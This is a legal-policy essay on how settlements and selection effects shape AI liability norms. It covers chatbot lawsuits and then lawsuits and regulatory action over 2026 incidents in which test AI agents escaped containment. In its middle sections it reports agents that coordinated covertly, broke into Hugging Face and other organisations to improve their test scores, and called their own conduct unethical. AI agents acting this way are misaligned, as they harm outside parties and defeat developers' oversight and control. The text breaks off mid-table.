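Several of the European disputes over chatbots ended before anyone answered the main legal question. Most lawsuits also end before judgment, and the few that reach one are not a random sample of the harm people suffer. Economists call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

Suppose chatbots harm 1,000 people in a year. For 900 of them, the harm is too small to be worth a lawsuit or too diffuse to trace to one company. One of them, for example, loses $200 on bad tax advice, and another slowly stops seeing friends. The remaining 100 people sue, 95 of them settle, and judges decide five cases. Those five judgments set the norm for the industry, although they involve only 0.5% of the people harmed.

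The five judgments may also be unrepresentative. If 20 of the 1,000 harms are suicides, and four of the five judgments concern a suicide, suicides make up 2% of the harms but 80% of the judgments. A company that learned its duties from the judgments would work hard on conversations about self-harm, which is worthwhile, but it would learn nothing about its duties when giving tax advice.

The results can also mislead. Suppose the company was plainly at fault in 60 of the 100 suits and plainly blameless in 30, and the other ten were close. Both sides can predict how the 90 clear cases would end, so they settle them, along with five of the close ones. If the company wins three of the five that remain, it will seem to be blameless in most cases, even though it was plainly at fault in 60 of the 100. Nobody knows the real proportions for AI, because many settlements are confidential and people who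 never sue leave no record in court.

### Which suits reach a judgment

The standard theory comes from Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. A trial costs both sides money, so they will normally settle unless they disagree about who would win. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the condition for a trial, which in slightly simpler notation is:

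P − D > (C − S) / J

Whether a dispute goes to trial depends on how far the two sides disagree about the plaintiff's chance of winning, how much the damages are, and how much less a settlement would cost the two sides together than a trial. If the damages are $1 million and settling would save $200,000, the plaintiff's estimate of that chance must be more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's for the case to go to trial.

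Disagreements that large are likely only in close cases. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the company's conduct fell exactly on the legal line and so sees a 50% chance of winning. The company judges its conduct more favourably by one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error, and puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, and the case goes to trial. Now suppose the company behaved so well that even the plaintiff sees only a 2% chance of winning. The same difference in judgment puts the company's estimate at 0.1%. The gap is about two points, and they settle.

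Priest and Klein are best known for predicting that plaintiffs will tend to win about half of the cases that reach trial. Klerman and Lee report that most later models don't support this prediction and that the data give it only modest support, though Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, found that the fuller model fitted four of the six types of case they examined. Priest and Klein's more basic claim, that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, is supported by nearly all the models and a large body of evidence. They also thought that nothing could be learned from win rates at trial about the law or the quality of the claims, which seems to have been too pessimistic.

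The simple version assumes that the defendant would lose exactly what the plaintiff would win. A company that faces hundreds of similar claims has more to lose, because a bad ruling will help the other claimants. *Why the "haves" come out ahead* (Galanter, 1974) divides litigants into "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, and "repeat players", who go often. A repeat player can afford to lose money on one case if that improves the law for later ones. It settles the cases it might lose and fights the ones likely to produce a helpful precedent. Most one-shotters would rather have a guaranteed payment now than a precedent they will never use.

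The effect can be large. In the close case above, the plaintiff expected to win $500,000 on average and the company expected to lose $160,000. The difference of $340,000 was more than the $200,000 a settlement would save, so a trial made sense to both. Suppose a loss would cost the company $3 million, including the claims that would follow. Its expected loss rises to $480,000, and the difference falls to $20,000. That is less than a settlement would save, so the parties settle and no judge decides the case.

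But repeat players don't always settle. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) notes that they may refuse to settle a case that a one-shotter would, and a company that pays too readily will probably attract more claims. Lempert, in *A Classic at 25*, doubted that anyone had shown that repeat playing matters in litigation at all. Klerman and Lee, however, report partial support for the prediction that the side with more at stake will win more of the trials.

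### How a memorable case can distort a rule

Even a case chosen at random could mislead a judge. Schauer (2006), a legal philosopher, argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that a judge who decides one dispute also makes law for many others while looking at only one set of facts. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The case in the courtroom is the easiest example for the judge to think of, so the judge is liable to assume that future disputes will resemble it.

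Schauer's argument goes against one of the main reasons for preferring test cases, that real facts keep lawmaking sensible. A judge who has spent weeks on the death of a 14-year-old might decide that a chatbot must end any conversation that mentions self-harm. That rule might have protected the child, but it would also cut off a nurse asking about a patient or an adult with nobody else to talk to, and neither of them is in court to object. Legislators also react to single tragedies, but they can at least ask for evidence about other users.

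*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how the same habit can spread through a society. People who know little about a risk rely on what others seem to believe, so each repetition of a frightening story makes the risk look more likely. Doubters keep quiet to avoid appearing callous. One of the paper's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old chemical dump. Alarm there led to evacuations from 1978 and helped produce a costly national clean-up law in 1980, although Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of serious harm to residents was weak.

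A vivid harm can still be real, and teenagers' deaths are serious enough that even a few may justify a simple precaution, such as the break reminders in California's SB 243. The distortion caused by vivid cases is more worrying when a precaution is burdensome, or when attention to one harm leaves nobody working on another.

### When later cases correct the first one

Supporters of case-by-case norms can reply that the first ruling doesn't have to be right, because later litigants will challenge it. Priest made a version of this argument in 1977. Bad rules cause expensive disputes, which people fight harder over, so courts can be expected to revisit bad rules more often than good ones. The formula in his 1984 article with Klein gives the same result. If the stakes rise from $1 million to $10 million and settling still saves $200,000, the two sides will go to trial if their estimates of the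 plaintiff's chance of winning differ by just over two percentage points.

Later cases can correct a bad rule only if the people it hurts can sue, and the 900 in the example can't. The lawsuits also have to end in judgments, on facts different enough to show what was wrong with the first ruling. The court must be free to depart from that ruling, which is easy if a trial judge made it and much harder if a supreme court did. The correction also has to come before companies have designed their products around the mistake.

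The early internet is a good test of whether decided cases represent the wider problem. In 1991 a federal judge ruled in favour of the online service CompuServe in a libel case, because it did not review what appeared on its forums and had no reason to know about the libel. Prodigy, another American online service, by contrast screened posts for offensive words, had board leaders who could remove messages, and advertised itself as a family service. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on Prodigy's "Money Talk" bulletin board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud, and the firm sued Prodigy for libel. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge, Stuart Ain, held that Prodigy's control over posts made it a publisher, responsible for them much as a newspaper is for the readers' letters it prints.

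Prodigy received about 60,000 posts a day. Suppose 60 of them were libellous and its moderators caught 50. The company would be liable for the ten they missed. If it sacked the moderators, all 60 would stay up, but it could argue, as CompuServe did, that it knew nothing about them. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by letting its boards get worse.

The case was very unrepresentative of libel cases. The parties settled that autumn, which ruled out an appeal. Stratton Oakmont agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request for Ain to reconsider, but Ain refused in December, partly because he thought such a new area of law needed a precedent. Two of the firm's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, so the user had been broadly right about the firm.

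Congress overrode the ruling on 8 February 1996, less than nine months after Ain made it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, quoted in *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Another clause protects services that remove offensive material in good faith. New York's highest court did not take the opposite approach to Ain's until December 1999, in another case against Prodigy.

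Congress, rather than a court, quickly corrected the bad early ruling. The mistake threatened an industry that could explain the problem to legislators, an advantage that people with small, scattered losses rarely have. Nobody seems to have measured how many services cut back on moderation in those nine months. The correction also did much more than undo one judgment. Courts read Section 230 broadly, and Schneier describes a continuing dispute over whether it has gone too far. Vivid stories could also influence Congress. The same Act banned indecent material online after a summer of alarmed press coverage of internet pornography, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the main bans in 1997.

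### What the chatbot suits have decided

Five disputes show how far courts have got with chatbots.

| Case | What a court decided | What remains open | What a settlement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Canada, February 2024 | The airline was liable for its chatbot's false statement about a discount | How accurate a chatbot must be, and whether a clear warning would protect its owner | Nothing |
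| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, US, May 2025 | Most claims over a teenager's suicide could proceed, with the app counting as a product for some of them | Whether the app was defective, whether it caused the death, and whether its output is protected speech | A trial and an appeal on all three questions |
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, US, filed August 2025 | Only that one judge should handle it with similar cases | Whether OpenAI is liable at all | Nothing so far |
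| Google's AI summaries, Germany, June 2026 | Google is liable for false summaries as its own statements | Whether other courts will agree | Nothing reported |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI, US, filed June 2026 | No reported ruling on liability | Whether OpenAI broke the law, and whether a court can restrict how it develops models | Nothing so far |

Of the five cases, only Air Canada's fits the theory badly. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. A repeat player that cared about precedent would have paid him. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, then argued before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal called the idea that a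 chatbot might be a separate legal entity "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

Air Canada may not have noticed that Moffatt's claim was a test case. The tribunal is cheap to use, so Moffatt could pursue a loss that ordinarily nobody would sue over. A cheap procedure changes which harms get a ruling, probably for the better. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot took place in November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Companies that deploy chatbots can safely conclude that they are responsible for what a chatbot tells customers about company policies, but they cannot conclude much about chatbots that give medical advice.

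*Garcia* fits the theory closely. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to slides in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the defence compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games, and argued that product liability does not apply to a service or to ideas. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, but its headline overstates her ruling. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and she treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not about the ideas it expressed. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) adds that the ruling also allowed claims against an upstream technology provider.

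Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The next stage would have tested them, and it would have been expensive. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) points out that a defendant who eventually wins on the law may first have to hand over internal testing and risk assessments. In Priest and Klein's formula, higher trial costs make a settlement more likely. Garcia's case was settled in the round that Mills dates to January 2026. Lawyers still cite the ruling, but it is one trial judge's view of unproven facts, and no appeals court will review it.

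*Raine* might still produce a fuller answer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, defective design and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A trial would have to decide whether ChatGPT caused his death, and no American court has yet decided that question for any chatbot.

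That trial is probably a long way off. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) put *Raine* and 11 other suits into one coordinated proceeding in February. OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. The order also paused arguments over whether the complaints were legally sufficient until a new judge took charge. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the new judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. There appears to have been no ruling on liability by early December.

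Coordinating the lawsuits before one judge could make the eventual norm more representative. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that lawyers expected at least 50 suits. With that many cases, a judge can choose a varied set for early trial. But if each side nominates its strongest cases, the trials will show the extremes. OpenAI can also still settle any case it fears losing.

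Most of the first group of suits involve adults, although the public debate has concentrated on teenagers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) published the motion for coordination, which described eight cases. Only two involved minors. Five involved deaths, those of the two minors and of three adults aged 23, 26 and 48. Better age checks would not have helped most of these plaintiffs. If five of every eight people harmed by ChatGPT had died, the product would presumably have left the market long ago, so the suits must heavily over-represent the worst outcomes.

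Lawyers who specialise in these cases partly make up for their clients' lack of experience. According to the motion, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project brought the first American wrongful-death suit against an AI company and have since represented several other families. They can reuse evidence and arguments from earlier cases, but the client decides whether to accept a settlement.

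The selection is even more severe for false statements. The German court rejected Google's argument that users know they should check AI summaries. Schneier cites tests that found errors in about 10% of summaries and calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong ones every second. This assumes that every search generates a summary, so the true figure must be lower, but even a hundredth of that rate would be about five billion wrong summaries a year. Only a tiny fraction will reach a court, mostly those that damage somebody's reputation. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler whom a Google summary falsely identified as a sex offender, is suing in Ontario. Somebody who follows a wrong summary about a medicine may never learn where the mistake came from.

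The German ruling may still lead to improvements well beyond defamation, because Google can't easily make its summaries accurate only about people who might sue. But if Google can avoid defaming people without making its summaries more accurate in general, for instance by showing no summary when a search includes a person's name, the norm will protect reputations without reducing other errors.

State governments are better placed than individuals to bring the missing harms to court. They can sue on behalf of the public without finding one person with a large loss, and they usually want a change in conduct as well as money. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and sought to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco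 moment* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida has also asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails. Schauer would worry about the guardrails request, since a judge who had heard evidence about shootings and suicides would be setting conditions for developing models of every kind.

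Eight more states sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their complaints cover bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking, as well as violence and suicide. Almost nobody would sue alone over the first two. Texas and Oregon have also sued, bringing the total to at least 11 states (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*; EconoTimes, *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit*, 2026).

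With so many courts involved, a mistake by one judge is less likely to become the rule everywhere. But the eight October suits share lawyers, and long passages of the complaints are identical, so the judges will mostly see the same examples. They may disagree about the law without learning anything new about the harm. The states could also settle together, as state attorneys general did with Meta in August over teenagers' use of social media. OpenAI would then have new obligations, but the courts would still not have decided what other chatbot companies owe their users.

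## The first cases about AI agents that broke out of testing

The chatbot lawsuits concern products that people had chosen to use. During company tests in the summer of 2026, AI models harmed organisations that had no part in the testing.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that a swarm of AI agents had hacked part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agents were its own and had left a supposedly isolated test environment. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unapproved message board to coordinate. About 700 of them carried out the attack.

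OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, without the filters it normally uses to stop dangerous cyber activity. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents were looking for data that would improve their test scores. They obtained confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

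Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, apparently misidentifying them as part of the exercise. No physical injuries have been reported from any of these incidents. The known harm is exposed data and the work of dealing with the break-ins.

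A nonprofit, the state of California and the European Commission have each tried to establish what a developer owes to outsiders when its AI agent breaks out of testing. None appears to have obtained a ruling by early December 2026.

### A hacking claim brought by a bystander

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. CNBC reported that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm its rogue systems caused. Hugging Face would have been the natural plaintiff. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *WIRED* that his group went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons".

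The suit relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which forbids anyone to "knowingly and without permission" access a computer or cause someone else's computer to be accessed. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code. The federal hacking statute would have been harder to use because its main provisions require *intentional* access.

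Only the owner or lessee of a computer or its data can sue under section 502 itself, and LASST is neither, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. A private plaintiff can't win damages under it, but LASST is seeking an injunction.

LASST does have to show that OpenAI's conduct cost it money or property. The complaint says staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association go ahead with a suit against the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to an Aetna policy. The court required that the work serve a mission the group already had, and that its cost be separate from the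 cost of the lawsuit. OpenAI can argue that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work, or that the briefings were preparation for suing. A federal court would probably be less receptive, since the U.S. Supreme Court said in 2024 that a group cannot give itself standing to sue by spending money.

Because LASST isn't asking for money, OpenAI cannot end the case with a refund, as Australia's welfare agency tried to do in the robodebt cases. OpenAI could still argue that it has fixed its testing and that an injunction is unnecessary. The complaint counters that argument by listing other incidents, including an attack on the software library RubyGems in May, as evidence that the agents will probably break out again.

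The injunction would forbid OpenAI to knowingly access computers without authorisation, directly or through AI agents it develops or uses. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that Whitmer hopes this would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. But apart from mentioning agents, the wording mostly repeats the statute. If another agent escaped, the two sides would have to argue again about whether OpenAI had acted "knowingly". The injunction would therefore share some of the vagueness for which the order in *LabMD* was struck down.

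### Whether OpenAI "knowingly" entered Hugging Face

The court will have to decide whether a company "knowingly" accesses a computer, or causes access to it, when its agent breaks in and no employee ordered it or knew about it at the time. Sokhansanj points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

LASST alleges that people at OpenAI caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness usually means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. LASST's best evidence is the dates in its complaint. The complaint says the agents had reached the internet by 26 May and taken control of an internal system by 26 June. OpenAI took that system offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. According to Law360's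 *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok.

OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The company's strongest answer is probably that knowing about a danger is different from knowing about a particular break-in. A driver who takes a car out with bad brakes is reckless, but doesn't knowingly hit the person who steps into the road. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known that the agents were inside Hugging Face until it was over. Restarting the tests after two days might show that staff thought they had fixed the problem. If they were wrong, that would be careless, but it wouldn't mean they knew about a break-in. LASST's case is much stronger if staff had already traced the RubyGems attack to their own agents by 7 July, but outsiders can't tell that from the dates alone.

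LASST could also rely on the agents' written reasoning, in which METR found that some had described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that, a court would ordinarily treat the company as knowing it, because the law attributes to a company what its staff learn in their jobs. Courts have not extended this rule to software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over trades made by an algorithm, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known. That was a sensible substitute because the program followed fixed rules, whereas OpenAI's agents followed a plan that no person had written.

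Treating an agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge would make developers liable for many break-ins that no person knew about. It would also give them a reason to stop recording that reasoning, much as the *Prodigy* ruling gave online services a reason to stop moderating. Those records are among the best ways to find out why an agent misbehaved.

### What Civil Code section 1714.46 changes

To stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, LASST cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI it developed, modified or used may not argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm and whether the harm was foreseeable.

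The section stops OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but LASST still has to prove every part of its claim, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI can still argue that it did not know what the agents were doing. LASST could reply that this amounts to the same defence, since the agents acting on their own is why nobody knew. If OpenAI can still argue that it did not know, the section has very little effect in a hacking case.

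OpenAI seems to have the better argument about the section's wording. The section would still matter in negligence and product-liability cases, where a plaintiff doesn't have to prove what the company knew about the particular event. In those cases, it would prevent a developer from claiming that the agent's unexpected choice broke the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm.

OpenAI may also object that the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's, since the section is about harm to the plaintiff. LASST would have to persuade the court that a few dozen hours of staff time count as harm the agents caused, a problem Hugging Face would not have had if it had sued.

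LASST's fallback argument, which doesn't require proof of knowledge, is that OpenAI's business is unfair because other people suffer the consequences of its unsafe decisions. California courts disagree about how to define an unfair practice, so a win on this ground would be easier to attack on appeal.

### California's own suit

California does not have LASST's problem with standing. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint describes far more than one attack. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The company has also warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems, and some of those agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. In one case,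 agents got administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords.

California's first claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which state law defines as a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. The legal question is whether testing a dangerous model without enough containment can be such an interference. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance finding against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. Liability did not require the companies to know which children the paint would poison. A court applying the same reasoning to OpenAI would ask whether the company knew that its tests endangered other people's systems, which is much easier to prove than knowledge of the Hugging Face break-in.

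But the paint companies had promoted a product to the public, while OpenAI was running an experiment it meant to keep contained. Some courts also distrust this use of nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law was a poor way to regulate products. California would have to show that the danger affected the public at large and not only the organisations the agents entered.

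The second claim is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about its testing. The FTC brought deception claims of this kind in Operation AI Comply. A court could decide whether OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people without saying how anyone should test a model.

California wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, and disgorgement, which here means giving up money rather than deleting models. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026) describes the money as coming from the high-risk parts of OpenAI's business. The state also seeks $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and the judge will have to decide what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts, the total is $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If each of a million misled users counts, it is $2.5 billion.

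OpenAI objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab faces. This is a weak legal defence. A defendant who complains of selective enforcement usually has to show that the government chose it for a forbidden reason, such as race or religion, and having the most conspicuous incident is not a forbidden reason.

The objection is stronger as an argument about what was reasonable. If Anthropic and Google also failed to contain their models, OpenAI can say that it met the standard of its industry. Courts consider industry practice but aren't bound by it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged". The case against OpenAI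 could also rest on differences between the labs, such as the number of incidents or the restart on 7 July.

OpenAI also has fair grounds to object to being singled out. LASST drew much of its account from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and the METR report released the same day, and a lab that had published less would be harder to sue. Bonta's complaint, however, says OpenAI answered a September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. No one appears to have filed a comparable suit against Anthropic or Google.

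### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal testing

In Europe, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is responsible for dealing with the same events. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the office had sent its first information requests to providers of the most advanced models. The requests cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the office found the documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over the break-ins.

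These inquiries are at an early stage. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. That was still the position on 6 December. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

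The Commission has to decide whether the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies to an unreleased model that a developer is testing internally. Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. Both summer incidents happened during tests, so several lawyers think the Act does not cover them. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who calls the Act "product legislation" built around the moment a company puts something on the market.

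The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. It can cite article 55, which requires developers to deal with risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has also said that OpenAI failed to file a report on the RubyGems incident that the Act required, and no report would have been due if the exemption covered all internal testing.

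The Commission could also argue that the test stopped being a laboratory test once the agents reached the internet, because article 2(8) itself says the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial that a company runs outside the laboratory to collect data, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

One way to reconcile the two articles is to look at what happened to the model afterwards. A developer that sells a model in the EU would have to show that it had assessed the risks of developing it, including any breakouts. A model that was never released would stay exempt. This reading gives some effect to both articles, but a developer could avoid scrutiny of its worst test by never releasing the model involved, which would not help the outsiders whose systems the model entered. The answer would also depend on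 which versions OpenAI and Anthropic were testing and whether they went on to sell them.

Both companies have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to report serious incidents and reassess risks afterwards. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could check whether the companies had kept those promises. He was less hopeful about the power to pull a model from the market, because a company can reply that it has already shut that model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators say which precautions they might require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed the problem.

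The Commission wants to know whether the agents hit any organisation based in the EU. California's complaint mentions at least one likely example, the German site DseWiki. Only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so opening an office in Dublin would not help a company here the way it helped OpenAI against Italy's regulator.

### Which outcomes would guide other developers

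The two Californian suits would need a published opinion from the state's Court of Appeal to bind other trial courts in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. If a company challenged a Commission decision on the AI Act's exemption, the EU's courts would make the final ruling. The table assumes that the cases reach these courts.

| Outcome | What other developers would learn |
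|---|---|
| LASST loses on standing | Nothing about agents, only that campaign groups may be unable to sue over them |
| OpenAI acted knowingly because its staff had seen earlier breakouts | To stop testing after a breakout until they have fixed the cause, but little about liability for a first one |
| OpenAI acted knowingly because its agents did | That they could be liable for a break-in that no employee knew about |
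| OpenAI did not act knowingly, and section 1714.46 makes no difference | That plaintiffs will need negligence or nuisance claims, since hacking law seldom reaches an agent acting alone |
| Poorly contained testing is a public nuisance | That the testing itself can be unlawful, though how much containment is enough would depend on OpenAI's facts |
| OpenAI misled the public about its testing | To be accurate about their own testing, or say less about it |
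| The AI Act covers internal testing | That they must assess the risk of a breakout before they run the test, if they sell powerful models in the EU |
| The exemption applies | That the Act leaves pre-release testing to other laws |

The two results that seem most likely to go against OpenAI, on earlier warnings and on misleading statements, also depend most on its own conduct. A developer that had never had a breakout and had published nothing about its testing could conclude that neither judgment applied to it. The questions about the agents' knowledge and the AI Act's exemption are more abstract, so the answers would apply to every developer.

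All of these cases could also end by agreement. California can settle, as other states have with technology companies, and the AI Act lets the Commission make a company's promises binding and close the matter. Either would work like an FTC consent order. LASST may be the least willing to settle without some change in how OpenAI tests its models, because it mainly wants a precedent, but its case is also the easiest to dismiss without answering the question it raises.

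### The Senate's liability proposal

Congress could answer the question about knowledge before any court does. On 30 September, the day after LASST sued, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, argued that if a company makes an agent recklessly and the agent shuts down a hospital or a bank, "the people who made it" should be responsible. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day.

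The bill would amend the federal hacking statute and create both criminal and civil liability, according to the Chinese-language news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the aim as punishing users for reckless deployment and developers for reckless design. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

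Under that test, the arguments about who knew what on 7 July would matter much less. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability, so it knew they had some. The dispute would be about whether its precautions were reasonable. Courts are used to that question, but *LabMD* shows the risk of attaching penalties to the word "reasonable", and judges demand more clarity from a criminal law than from a civil one.

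Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that hacking laws could be of limited use because legislators wrote them for human offenders and they require proof of intent. He thought that state tort law and the FTC's Section 5 could already support civil cases. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also wanted Congress to go further than Hawley by imposing strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for serious injuries or deaths linked to an AI cyberattack. This rule would not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

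The bill's prospects look poor. Most Republicans at the hearing stressed competition with China. President Trump had just announced safety commitments signed by AI executives, which he called "morally binding". Reports differ on whether Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced the bill or only announced it, and there is no sign of a vote by early December.

A separate Senate draft could affect the California cases more directly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, those could include Section 1714.46, which might be overridden before any court has decided what it means. Older and more general laws, such as those on hacking and nuisance, would be more likely to survive.

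## Whether norms from early incidents carry over to advanced AI

The break-in at Hugging Face did limited harm, but a more capable system that escaped its developer's control might do damage that nobody could repair. Yet courts and regulators are working out their early norms from incidents like Hugging Face, and before that from chatbots, photo apps and a review generator. Schauer's warning that judges expect future disputes to look like the one in front of them applies here with some force. Whether an early norm will be of use later depends on four conditions:

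- The later danger resembles the early one in the respects that matter to the norm.
- The legal ground still applies.
- The remedy still works.
- Someone able to pay can put the harm right afterwards.

A norm that prevents harm doesn't need to meet the last condition. Most early norms must meet it, because they come from disputes over past events and rely on someone paying or making amends. The table tests four early norms.

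| Norm | Is the danger similar? | Does the legal ground apply? | Does the remedy work? | Can anyone put the harm right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete models built with unlawful data | Partly; a dangerous model may contain no unlawful data | Only if the developer broke the law in building or using the model | Yes, while the developer holds the only copies | Deletion repairs nothing that has already happened |
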